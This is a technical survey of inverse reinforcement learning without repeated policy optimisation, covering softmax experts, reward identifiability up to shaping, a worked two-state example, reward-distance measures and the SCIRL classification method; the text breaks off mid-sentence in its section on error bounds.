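# Model-free inverse reinforcement learning via classification

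## Learning a reward without repeated policy optimisation

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring the reward that would explain an agent's recorded decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects a high total score over time. For many tasks, nobody can write the scores down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses driving as an example. A driver trades speed against following distance, pedestrians and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Although both researchers were competent drivers, they doubted that they could state the weights, which is much harder than showing someone how to drive.

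In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell gave algorithms for the inverse problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. They wanted to teach machines skills and to find out what rewards natural systems optimise. Economists had already been estimating preferences from sequences of choices for over a decade. The standard algorithms in both fields repeatedly solved the ordinary problem, finding the best policy for a given reward, in order to solve the inverse one. Several later methods replace this repeated optimisation with classification, the prediction of a label from labelled examples.

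### The decision problem and its inverse

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step an agent is in a state s and takes an action a, and the environment moves it to a next state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). The reward r(s,a) scores the choice. Rewards t steps ahead count for γ^t of their face value, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The state value V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards, and the action value Q(s,a) is the same quantity when the agent starts with action a. The two fit together in one equation:

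Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')]

An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads, averaged over the possible next states.

In the inverse problem, the analyst has demonstrations, which consist of states, actions and next states recorded from an agent conventionally called "the expert". The demonstrations don't include rewards, and according to Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, this is what makes the problem inverse. The expert need not be especially skilled. Kang's examples include workers choosing between job offers and customers redeeming coupons.

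A simpler option is behaviour cloning, which ignores rewards and estimates the expert's policy by supervised prediction of actions from states. That may be enough to reproduce the same behaviour in the same surroundings. Estimating a reward is useful mostly when the surroundings change. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study of Denmark's tax on new cars, which had long been among the highest in the world and had hardly varied, so past behaviour held little direct evidence about a lower tax. The economists estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how they would buy and trade cars under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Rawat and Rust also report the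 largest published application they know of, a reward with 360 million parameters that Google Maps researchers estimated from 110 million trips. Routes chosen with it improved a global measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

The other reason to learn a reward is to inspect it. A health economist may want to know how physicians weigh risk against benefit, which a table of their treatment decisions does not show directly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) narrows the case for exact rewards, though. When the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay fixed, the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities ranks any two policies exactly as the expert's reward would. The reward itself matters for predicting behaviour under new dynamics or a new discount factor, and for interpreting the reward's structure. Many different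 rewards explain the same behaviour, and this ambiguity causes the most trouble in those same uses.

### The nested procedure and its cost

Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, such as "in the middle lane" or "has just hit another car". Their algorithm runs as follows.

1. Pick any policy and compute the discounted total of each feature that it accumulates on average.
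2. Find the weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is below a tolerance ε.
4. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for the reward with those weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

Step 4 is the inner loop, which solves a complete reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds of the outer loop is at most of the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)), but the computation in each round depends on step 4. The algorithm is guaranteed to find a policy that performs about as well as the expert's under the expert's own reward, though it may never find that reward. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, the classical method in economics, also has an outer and an inner loop. An outer search maximises the likelihood of the observed choices, and an inner routine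 solves for Q at every trial value of the reward parameters.

When the transition probabilities are known and the number of states |S| is finite, the inner loop can start from a guess at V and apply the value equation repeatedly. As Rawat and Rust set out, each sweep takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, where |A| is the number of actions, and shrinks the error by a factor of γ. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes ten sweeps at γ = 0.5 and nearly 700 at γ = 0.99. Policy iteration, the main alternative, needs only a few rounds, but each requires solving a linear system, which takes on the order of |S|³ operations, or about 69 billion on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Either method must be rerun for every reward that the outer loop tries.

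*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) compares the training time of a nested method with that of a method from economics, which estimates the expert's policy once and never optimises a policy for a trial reward. On a 16-by-16 grid, the nested method took 32 seconds and the other took 2.4. On a 64-by-64 grid, they took 10,699 and 104 seconds, so the gap grew from 13-fold to about 100-fold. Both methods used known transition probabilities, so the time saved came from avoiding repeated optimisation, not from doing without a model. The recovered rewards were similar when there were plenty of demonstrations, but with few demonstrations the nested method did better in a task whose features generalised well across states.

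The problem is worse when the transition probabilities are unknown and the inner loop must learn by trial and error. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) proved that in the worst case, a nested algorithm needs a number of interactions that grows as |A|^T to come within half the best attainable value of the expert's performance, where |A| is the number of actions and T is the length of an episode. With two actions and thirty steps, |A|^T exceeds a billion. They found it perverse to reduce imitation, a fairly easy problem, to repeatedly solving a hard one. Their method restarts the learner in states that the expert visited, which reduces the interactions per round to a polynomial number but still requires interaction with an environment. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) also keeps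 the inner loop and uses the demonstrations to speed it up.

### Model-free, and three ways to treat the policy

Russell's original definition of inverse reinforcement learning, quoted in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018), lists a model of the physical environment among the things given. Model-free methods instead use sampled transitions (s, a, s') directly and neither know nor estimate P(s'|s,a). Rawat and Rust follow this reinforcement learning convention, but note that economists often describe work on historical data as model-based because the data could be used to estimate P. The samples may come from new interaction or from a fixed dataset, and a method that needs only the fixed dataset is offline. Osa and colleagues warn that replacing a model with samples can take many trajectories.

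Whether a method needs a model is separate from whether it has an inner loop. A nested algorithm can run its inner loop by trial and error, without a model. The fast method that Sanghvi and colleagues timed has no inner loop but uses a model.

Inverse reinforcement learning algorithms fall into three groups according to how much policy optimisation they do while learning the reward. Fully nested algorithms solve for the optimal policy at every candidate reward. Alternating algorithms improve the policy a little after each change of reward, without needing it to reach its optimum before the next change. Examples are the single-loop algorithm of Zeng and Garcia (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, and, in practice, adversarial training, in which a classifier and a learner improve against each other. The third group finds the reward with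 no policy optimisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* does this by fitting a classifier for the expert's actions, followed by regressions for a value function. The reward step of *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) also avoids policy optimisation and trains each of its components once.

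Methods that skip repeated policy optimisation can still account for the future. They may still have to evaluate a policy by computing the values that follow from it, but for one fixed policy this is a linear problem that requires no search for better actions. Zeng and Garcia objected that two earlier fast methods estimated the policy well but sacrificed the accuracy of the reward estimate for speed. A poor reward estimate would defeat the purpose for anyone who wants to predict behaviour in a changed environment.

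### The softmax policy and the soft Bellman equation

An exactly optimal agent would nearly always take the same action in the same state. Real experts do not, and a model that gives their deviations probability zero cannot explain the data. Most of the methods therefore assume a softmax policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its action value:

π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b)

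The value of a state becomes V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s,b), a smoothed maximum that exceeds the largest action value by at most log |A|. Combining this with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')] gives the soft Bellman equation. Kang proves that this equation has exactly one bounded solution for any given reward. Applying the right-hand side to two guesses at Q shrinks the gap between them to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated application makes all guesses converge to the same Q.

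Read from right to left, the equation gives the reward:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V(s')]

We can recover the reward from Q by computing V, averaging it over next states, and subtracting, without optimising a policy. The softmax formula also implies log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and hence V(s') = Q(s',a') − log π(a'|s') for any action a'. Substituting this into the soft Bellman equation removes the logarithm of a sum, and the resulting equation is linear in Q once the policy is known. An estimate of the expert's policy therefore replaces much of the inner loop's computation.

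Machine learning researchers derive this model by assuming that the agent maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. Economists derive the same equations from dynamic discrete choice models, in which each action's payoff includes a random shock that only the agent sees. The agent always takes the best action, but to an observer who cannot see the shocks, its choices follow softmax probabilities. This requires the shocks to be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail. Kang shows that when the shocks have mean zero and unit scale and the entropy bonus has weight one, the two models imply the same distribution of states and actions, so no amount of such data would let an observer distinguish them. Besides the reward, V includes the entropy bonus in the first model and the average benefit of picking an action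 with a favourable shock in the second.

### A world with two states

A small example has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch. Moves are deterministic and γ = 0.5. Staying gives a reward of 0 in either state. Switching gives ln 10 ≈ 2.303 in A and ln 0.4 ≈ −0.916 in B.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward | Q | exp(Q) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | 0 | 1.609 | 5 | 0.2 |
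| A | switch | B | 2.303 | 2.996 | 20 | 0.8 |
| B | stay | B | 0 | 0.693 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | switch | A | −0.916 | 0.693 | 2 | 0.5 |

The exponentials sum to 25 in A and to 4 in B, so V(A) = ln 25 = 3.219 and V(B) = ln 4 = 1.386. These values reproduce the table. For example, staying in A is worth 0 + 0.5 × ln 25 = ln 5, and switching in A is worth ln 10 + 0.5 × ln 4 = ln 20. The rearranged equation recovers the rewards directly. For switching in B, it gives 0.693 − 0.5 × 3.219 = −0.916. An inner loop that starts from V = 0 reaches only V(A) = 2.98 and V(B) = 1.14 after three sweeps, and a nested algorithm would run the loop again for the next candidate reward.

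In B the expert switches half the time. Switching there gives 0.916 less immediate reward than staying, and only the value of reaching A makes up for the difference. Someone who saw only the policy might miss this and conclude that the expert does not care which action it takes in B. If the same expert ignored future rewards (γ = 0), its probability of switching would fall to 0.4/1.4, or 0.286, in B and rise to 10/11, or 0.909, in A. A cloned policy would still predict 0.5 and 0.8.

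### Two classification tasks

The first task is to predict which action the expert takes in a given state. With enough visits to A and B, a classifier that outputs probabilities will learn that the probability of switching is 0.8 in A and 0.5 in B. In A the log-odds of switching are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386, which equals the difference between the two action values. In B the log-odds are 0, although the rewards for the two actions differ by 0.916. The classifier therefore gives differences in Q within a state, and recovering rewards from them also requires information about where each action leads.

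The other task is to tell whether a piece of data came from the expert or from another source, using a classifier called a discriminator. If the other source is an agent that picks its actions by coin toss, and it contributes as many visits to A as the expert does, then a switch in A is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as likely under the expert. The ideal discriminator gives that switch a probability of 0.8/1.3, or 0.615, of being the expert's. The density ratio, here 1.6, carries information about the expert's preferences, but only relative to the other source. Some methods keep that source fixed. Others use the learner's current behaviour, so the ideal discriminator changes every time the learner improves.

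## How far behaviour determines a reward

Even with a perfect classifier of the expert's actions, many rewards fit equally well, and more demonstrations from the same expert in the same environment cannot distinguish between them. Any of these rewards will do for some purposes, but for others the analyst has to add an assumption that does not come from the demonstrations.

### The rewards that fit

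Let Φ be any bounded function that assigns a number to each state. Shaping turns a reward r into

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s')]

The agent collects an extra Φ(s) in its current state and pays back the discounted Φ of the state it reaches. Kang gives a short proof that this leaves the softmax policy unchanged. Let Q and V be the values under r, and try Q + Φ as the action value under r̃. Adding Φ(s) to every action value in a state raises the log of their summed exponentials by Φ(s), so the state value becomes V + Φ. The right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation is then

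r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s')] + γ E[V(s') + Φ(s')] = Q(s,a) + Φ(s)

So Q + Φ solves the equation, which has only one bounded solution. In the softmax formula, the factor exp Φ(s) multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

Conversely, two rewards that produce the same softmax policy can differ only by shaping. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), any reward that produces π must equal log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')], where V is that reward's state value. Subtracting one such reward from another cancels log π and leaves a shaping term, with Φ equal to the difference between the two state values. Kang credits the result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice models in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved it for agents with an entropy bonus. They also showed that V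 can be any function of the state, and that each choice of V gives exactly one reward.

Counting unknowns gives the same answer. A problem with n states and k actions has nk rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so the policy supplies n(k−1) independent numbers, which leaves n degrees of freedom, one per state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces over a fixed horizon, where the reward can also take any value on state-action pairs the expert never visits.

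An expert who always takes the best action reveals much less about the reward than a softmax expert does. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so it is consistent with any expert who always takes the best action. A softmax expert's action probabilities also show how much better one action is than another. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a softmax policy determines how the expert's reward ranks all policies. An exactly optimal policy generally does not determine this ranking, except in trivial problems with one state and two actions.

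### The log-policy reward

Setting V to zero everywhere gives the simplest reward in the class, r(s,a) = log π(a|s). This reward always fits the policy exactly. Its exponentials are the action probabilities, which sum to one, and the log of one is zero, so V = 0 satisfies the soft Bellman equation. Behaviour cloning therefore already yields a valid reward for any policy that gives every action some probability.

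In the two-state example, the log-policy reward in state A is −1.609 for staying and −0.223 for switching. In state B, it is −0.693 for both actions. Shaping the true rewards with Φ = −V produces these values.

Some established methods implicitly make the same choice. One common form of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the product of its transition probabilities and the exponential of its summed rewards. Cao and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that the value function is constant, and therefore that the expert cares only about immediate reward.

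### Comparing policies in the same environment

The log-policy reward ranks policies correctly in an unchanged environment because the discounted shaping terms along any trajectory add up to

Φ(s₀) − γΦ(s₁) + γΦ(s₁) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … = Φ(s₀)

Every policy that starts in s₀ gains the same amount, so the difference between any two policies does not change.

For an agent that starts in B, always switching has a value of 0.313 under the true reward, and always staying has a value of 0. Under the log-policy reward, the values are −1.073 and −1.386, so the difference is 0.313 under both rewards.

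Skalse and Abate give the exact condition for two rewards to rank all policies in the same order. The rewards may differ by shaping and by a positive constant factor. If they also depend on the next state, they may assign different values to the possible next states, as long as the average for each state and action stays the same.

### When the environment changes

Shaping depends on the transition probabilities through E[Φ(s')], so a shaping term that was harmless in one environment may distort choices in another. Write E_old and E_new for averages over next states before and after a change. In the new environment, the shaped reward r̃ produces the same behaviour as

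r(s,a) + γ (E_new[Φ(s')] − E_old[Φ(s')])

The second term is zero for an action whose consequences have not changed. For the others, it acts as a false bonus or penalty.

Suppose that switching in B now leaves the agent in B. Both actions then lead to the same state, so only their immediate rewards affect the choice. Under the true reward, the expert stays with probability 1/(1 + 0.4), or 0.71. The log-policy reward gives both actions −0.693, so it predicts a probability of 0.50. With Φ = −V, the false bonus for switching is 0.5 × (3.219 − 1.386) = 0.916, which cancels the true penalty for switching.

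The log-policy reward predicts the old policy in every environment, because a continuation value of zero solves its soft Bellman equation for any transition probabilities and discount factor. Its forecasts of behaviour under new conditions are therefore the same as the cloned policy's.

Skalse and Abate proved that such transfer can fail badly when rewards may depend on the next state. After any change in the transition probabilities, however small, the rewards that fit the original behaviour include two that rank policies in almost exactly opposite orders. The same is true after any change in the discount factor, if actions affect where the agent goes. These are worst cases, which arise because Φ can be arbitrarily large, so its leftover can outweigh the true reward. A normalisation excludes such extremes, but its answer is right only if the added condition is true.

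### Ways to pick one reward

Each reward in the table exactly reproduces the original behaviour in the two-state example. The last column gives the predicted probability of staying in B once switching there no longer leads to A.

| Added condition | Reward for staying in B | Reward for switching in B | Predicted probability of staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying has reward 0 (true) | 0 | −0.916 | 0.71 |
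| State values are 0 (log-policy) | −0.693 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| Switching has reward 0 | −0.157 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Rewards in each state average 0 | 0.056 | −0.056 | 0.53 |
| Smallest sum of squared rewards | 0.136 | 0.186 | 0.49 |

Only the condition that is true of the expert gives the right forecast, and we cannot tell from the demonstrations which condition that is.

**Anchor action.** Economists usually assume that the reward of one action, the anchor, is known in every state. This gives one equation per state, which is enough to fix the n free numbers. In Rust's study of when a bus operator replaces engines, the anchor is replacement, whose cost the analyst knows. Elsewhere it is often doing nothing or keeping the status quo, and the anchor can differ between states. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent.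 That is correct for describing past behaviour, but in a forecast under new transition probabilities the anchor's reward becomes a factual claim, and the table shows what happens when that claim is false. The anchor must also appear often enough in the data to estimate its probability reliably.

**Fixed average reward.** When no action has a known reward, the analyst can fix a weighted average of the actions' rewards in each state. An anchor action is the special case in which one action has all the weight. Equal weights with an average of zero are convenient, but they assume that the average immediate reward is the same in every state. In the example, the true averages are 1.15 in A and −0.46 in B. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests taking the averages from other data. If the same policy produced a second dataset that records states and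 outcomes but not actions, the mean outcome in each state estimates the average reward under that policy. The analyst could also use historical outcomes to fix the long-run value of a reference policy, such as standard care in medicine.

**State-only reward.** Assuming that the reward depends only on the state restricts which behaviour is possible, so demonstrations can contradict the assumption, as the expert's do in the example. If only states mattered, equal probabilities in B would imply that A and B have the same value, while the probabilities in A would imply that B is worth 2.77 more. Where the assumption holds, Kang shows that behaviour determines the reward up to a constant only if the transitions make Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s')] depend on the action for every non-constant Φ. Adversarial methods that aim to recover a reward need this kind of assumption and several others.

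**Regulariser.** A numerical criterion can pick a reward without any knowledge of the task. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use a least-squares criterion weighted by how often the expert visits each state and action. This criterion gives a unique target for which they can prove error bounds. They describe the selected reward as a representative of the class, which need not be the expert's own reward. A penalty on large weights in a neural network has a similar effect but is harder to interpret, because the selected reward also depends on the architecture.

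Observing the same expert under different conditions would make the assumption unnecessary. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments, or two discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant if they differ enough in how actions affect future values. The changed two-state world meets this condition. The expert stays in B there with probability 0.71, which implies that switching gives 0.916 less reward than staying. The expert's even split in the original world then implies that the value of A is 1.833 higher than that of B, and every reward follows up to a constant. Both observations must come from agents with the same reward. If the two environments are nearly alike, the equations are poorly conditioned, so small errors in the estimated probabilities become large errors in the reward.

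### An unknown temperature

The softmax formula fixes the scale of the reward by setting the temperature τ to 1. More generally, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ), where τ sets how random the choices are. Demonstrations can therefore determine at most r/τ. An expert with τ = 2 and rewards for switching of 4.605 in A and −1.833 in B would behave exactly like the expert in the example, whose τ is 1.

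A wrong temperature does little harm for most purposes, because it multiplies all rewards by the same positive number and so preserves the signs of reward differences and the ranking of policies. Forecasts in a new environment remain correct if the expert's temperature stays the same. Measuring the size of a reward requires an outside scale, such as a reward whose value in money is known. Comparing people also requires one, because a person who chooses more erratically will appear to have weaker preferences.

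### An expert who is not softmax-optimal

People discount the future in ways that the softmax model does not allow for, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains. These departures do not make the model fit badly, because every policy that gives each action nonzero probability has a log-policy reward that fits it perfectly. The method returns a well-defined reward even if the expert was not pursuing it.

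Skalse and Abate studied which errors in the assumed model of behaviour still leave the ranking of policies intact. For the softmax model used here, only a wrong temperature does. The ranking can be wrong even when the expert follows a closely related model. For example, a "Boltzmann-rational" expert also applies the softmax formula, but to values that assume it will always take the best action in future. In the two-state example with the true rewards, such an expert switches with probability 0.77 in A and 0.54 in B. An analyst who uses the ordinary softmax model and correctly assumes that staying has reward 0 would infer rewards for switching of 1.94 in A and −0.55 in B, while the true values are 2.30 and −0.92. The inferred rewards are not the true rewards multiplied by a common factor, so they rank some pairs of policies wrongly.

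The discount factor is a more common source of error, since analysts often choose it by convention. With staying as the anchor, assuming a discount factor of 0.6 instead of the true 0.5 gives an inferred reward of −1.37 for switching in B. Assuming 0.9 gives −8.25. All of these rewards fit the demonstrations perfectly. Skalse and Abate proved that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can cause a large error in the reward. Their theorem covers the worst case and does not predict the typical error. In this example, the error in the reward grows smoothly with the error in the discount factor.

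They also showed that nearly identical policies can correspond to very different rewards. This matters for every method that starts from a classifier, since an estimated policy always differs a little from the true one. Their proof relies on rewards close to zero, under which the expert is almost indifferent between its actions. They consider such rewards unlikely in practice and suggest excluding them by setting a minimum size for the reward.

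Another response is to drop the softmax assumption, as Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) do in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Their method starts from several imperfect demonstrators and an upper limit on how far each falls short of the best possible return, and keeps the rewards that satisfy all the limits. The researchers construct datasets on which this set comes arbitrarily close to the correct one, while the errors of a maximum-entropy estimator and a ranking-based estimator do not shrink. However, someone has to supply the limits, and the set can still include a constant reward, under which all behaviour is equally good. The method then needs a further criterion to choose among the rewards, much as softmax methods do.

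### Measuring accuracy

In simulations, where the true reward is known, researchers can check a learned reward in several ways. These measures give different results because each leaves out different things. The next table compares the log-policy reward with the true reward in the original two-state world, where both produce the same policy.

| Measure | Result | Value for a perfect match |
|---|---|---|
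| Mean squared error | 2.37 | 0 |
| Mean squared error after setting the reward for staying to 0 in both | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation | 0.52 | 1 |
| EPIC distance, all transitions weighted equally | 0.32 | 0 |
| STARC distance | 0 | 0 |
| Return lost by a policy trained on the learned reward | 0 | 0 |

Mean squared error is of little use for comparing two rewards unless both satisfy the same normalisation. Even then, it penalises a wrong scale, which does not affect how policies are ranked. Skalse and Abate note that a reward is far from a large multiple of itself by this measure, even though both rank policies identically. They also note that a tiny reward is close to its negative, which reverses the ranking. Scale and constant shifts don't affect correlation, but shaping does.

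Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance called EPIC to ignore shaping as well. It applies to rewards R(s,a,s') that may depend on the next state, and it first converts each one to a standard form:

C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

Here S, S' and A are states and actions drawn independently from distributions the analyst chooses. If someone adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to R, the extra terms cancel. The distance ranges from 0 to 1 and equals √((1−ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions.

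EPIC does not use the transition probabilities, so it removes shaping only when the reward keeps the next state as an explicit input. The rewards in the example depend only on the state and action, with Φ(s') already averaged in, so EPIC gives a distance of 0.32 between them. This distance is informative because the two rewards lead to different behaviour when the transitions change, but it does not indicate an error within the original environment.

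Gleave and colleagues proved that a policy optimal for one reward loses at most 16K‖R‖D/(1−γ) under the other. D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ measures the size of the reward used for scoring, and K grows when the optimal policies make transitions that the chosen set covers poorly. The loss therefore goes to zero as D does, even in an unseen environment. But the bound is numerically loose. With two states, two actions and equal weights, K can be as large as 8, so at γ = 0.5 the limit is 256‖R‖D. EPIC may also query a learned reward on transitions that never occurred in training, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) warns that the reward's values are inaccurate there.

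*STARC* (2023) introduces a family of distances that use the transition probabilities and the discount factor. A STARC distance removes shaping and differences in scale, and it is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. It gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst attainable returns. *STARC* also proves that no distance of EPIC's type gives such an upper bound. This is compatible with the bound of Gleave and colleagues because their bound scales with the size of the reward rather than the range of returns, and a large reward can still make little difference to which policy is best. A STARC distance suits questions about one known environment and must be recomputed for another.

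The most common check trains a new policy on the learned reward and measures its return under the true one. This takes a lot of computation, and it requires the policy optimisation that classification methods avoid. A low return may be due to the training algorithm rather than the reward, and the return can be high even when the reward is seriously wrong. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C. A reward that ranks them A, C, B still sends the agent to A, and the error shows only when A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C instead of B. Retraining in a changed environment is a better test of a reward meant for transfer, although it covers only the changes that the tester tries.

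## Classifying the expert's actions with the structure of the decision problem

Between 2012 and 2014, researchers at the French engineering school Supélec and their collaborators published three methods that give an ordinary action classifier the information it lacks about where actions lead.

All three use a similarity between classifiers and optimal experts that *Around Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Score-based Classification* describes. Many classifiers compute a score q(s,a) for every action and pick the action with the highest score, just as an optimal expert picks the action with the highest action value. The scores of a classifier that imitates this expert therefore play the same role as action values. But the scores only have to rank the right action first in each state, whereas action values must also satisfy Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s')], which links the values of different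 states. Because this expert always picks the best action, V(s) is the largest action value in s, without the smoothing of the softmax model.

### A reward from the classifier's weights

Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*, introduced the first of the methods, SCIRL. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known state features, r(s) = θ·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the features of s and θ lists their weights. The feature expectation μ(s,a) is the discounted total of each feature, on average, when the agent starts in s with action a and follows the expert's policy afterwards:

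μ(s,a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Multiplying both sides by θ turns every φ into a reward, and the right-hand side becomes the expected discounted reward. So the action values of the expert's policy are

Q(s,a) = θ·μ(s,a)

The action values are linear in the feature expectations, with the same weights as the reward. A linear classifier that learns to predict the expert's actions from μ(s,a) therefore also learns the weights of a reward. The algorithm has three steps.

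1. Estimate μ(s,a) for every state in the demonstrations and every action available there.
2. Train a classifier with the score θ·μ(s,a) to rank the expert's action first.
3. Return the reward r(s) = θ·φ(s).

Abbeel and Ng compared the discounted feature totals of whole policies. SCIRL instead compares the expert's action with the alternatives in the same state, assuming that the expert's policy is followed after whichever action is taken. It therefore has to evaluate only the expert's policy and doesn't need to optimise any policy.

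Any classifier with a linear score will do for step 2. Klein and colleagues chose a large-margin classifier, which minimises

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ maxₐ (θ·μ(sᵢ,a) + L(sᵢ,a)) − θ·μ(sᵢ,aᵢ) ] + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

The sum runs over the N recorded pairs of a state sᵢ and an expert action aᵢ. The margin L is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for any other. The bracket is zero when the expert's action outscores every alternative by at least 1, and otherwise equals the largest shortfall. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets its strength.

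SCIRL avoids the trivial solution of zero reward everywhere because θ = 0 gives all actions the same score. The classifier would then choose at random, with an error rate of (|A|−1)/|A|, or 80 per cent with five actions, and every example would have the full loss of 1. When the feature expectations are exact, SCIRL avoids any other constant reward c for the same reason, since every action would have the value c/(1−γ).

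### A worked example

In the two-state world with γ = 0.5, the expert now goes to A and stays there. The features are state indicators, φ(A) = (1, 0) and φ(B) = (0, 1), so the two weights are the rewards for being in A and in B. If the expert stays in A, it collects the first feature forever, which gives (2, 0). If it switches in A, it spends one step in B and then returns for good, which gives (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) + 0.25 × (2, 0) = (1.5, 0.5).

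| State | Action | Expert's choice | True μ(s,a) | μ(s,a) from the heuristic below | Q with weights (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | yes | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| A | switch | no | (1.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | stay | no | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 |
| B | switch | yes | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

In both states, the true feature expectations of the expert's action exceed those of the alternative by (0.5, −0.5). For a margin of 1, the weight of A must therefore exceed the weight of B by at least 2. The smallest weights that achieve this are (1, −1), which the classifier finds as long as λ is small. These weights give a reward of 1 in A and −1 in B.

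### Estimating the feature expectations

Each component of μ(s,a) is the action value of the expert's policy under a reward equal to one feature, so any method for evaluating a fixed policy can estimate it. If the transition probabilities are known, one matrix inversion is enough for all the features. With a simulator and access to the expert's policy, the analyst can estimate μ by averaging over K simulated runs for each action in each of the N recorded states, which takes KN|A| runs in total. If neither is available, a least-squares method called LSTD-μ can fit μ to recorded transitions so that μ(s,a) ≈ φ(s) + γμ(s',a'), where a' is the action that the expert would take in s'. The transitions must include actions that the expert would not normally take, and the analyst must know what the expert would do in the states that follow.

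Demonstrations alone contain neither. They do show what follows the expert's own actions, so the discounted sum of features over the rest of a trajectory estimates μ(sᵢ,aᵢ). This estimate is noisy when transitions are random, and it deteriorates near the end of a trajectory, where few steps remain. For all other actions, Klein and colleagues proposed a heuristic:

μ(sᵢ,a) = γμ(sᵢ,aᵢ) for every a other than aᵢ

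The heuristic treats a wrong action as a delay of one step, during which the agent collects no features. In the doctoral thesis *Contributions à l'apprentissage par renforcement inverse*, Klein (2013) compares this to a driving-school car with dual controls. If a passenger briefly nudges the wheel, the driver corrects the error and carries on. Klein warns that the heuristic probably fails where the slightest deviation puts the agent in a situation from which it can hardly recover.

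The heuristic also fails in the two-state world, where every mistake is easy to undo. It gives (1, 0) for switching in A and (0.5, 0.5) for staying in B. The margin conditions require a weight of at least 1 for A and an average weight of at least 1 for the two states, and the smallest weights that satisfy both are (1, 1). The classifier predicts every expert action correctly and with the full margin, but these weights give both states the same reward, so every policy is optimal.

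This happens because, under the heuristic, the expert's action outscores the alternatives by (1−γ)θ·μ(sᵢ,aᵢ), which does not depend on what the alternatives do. The margin condition only requires the expert's own discounted reward to reach 1/(1−γ) from every recorded state, and a constant reward of 1 always meets it. The penalty on large weights may still lead to a more useful answer. With γ = 0.9, an expert who starts in B spends most of its discounted time in A, so meeting the conditions by raising the weight of A adds less to the penalty. The smallest weights are then about (1.10, 0.12), which correctly favour A. For any γ up to 0.5, however, the reward in this example is constant.

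The weights that minimise the objective under the heuristic are a sum of the expert's recorded feature totals, each multiplied by a non-negative number. If the features are one indicator per state, no state receives a negative reward, and states that never appear in the demonstrations receive zero. The learned reward therefore encourages an agent to go where the expert went, but it is the same for states the expert avoided and states the expert had no occasion to visit.

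### What the error bound covers

Klein and colleagues proved that the expert is close to optimal under the learned reward if the classifier and the feature expectations are both accurate. If V* is the best attainable value under that reward and V^E is the expert's value, then

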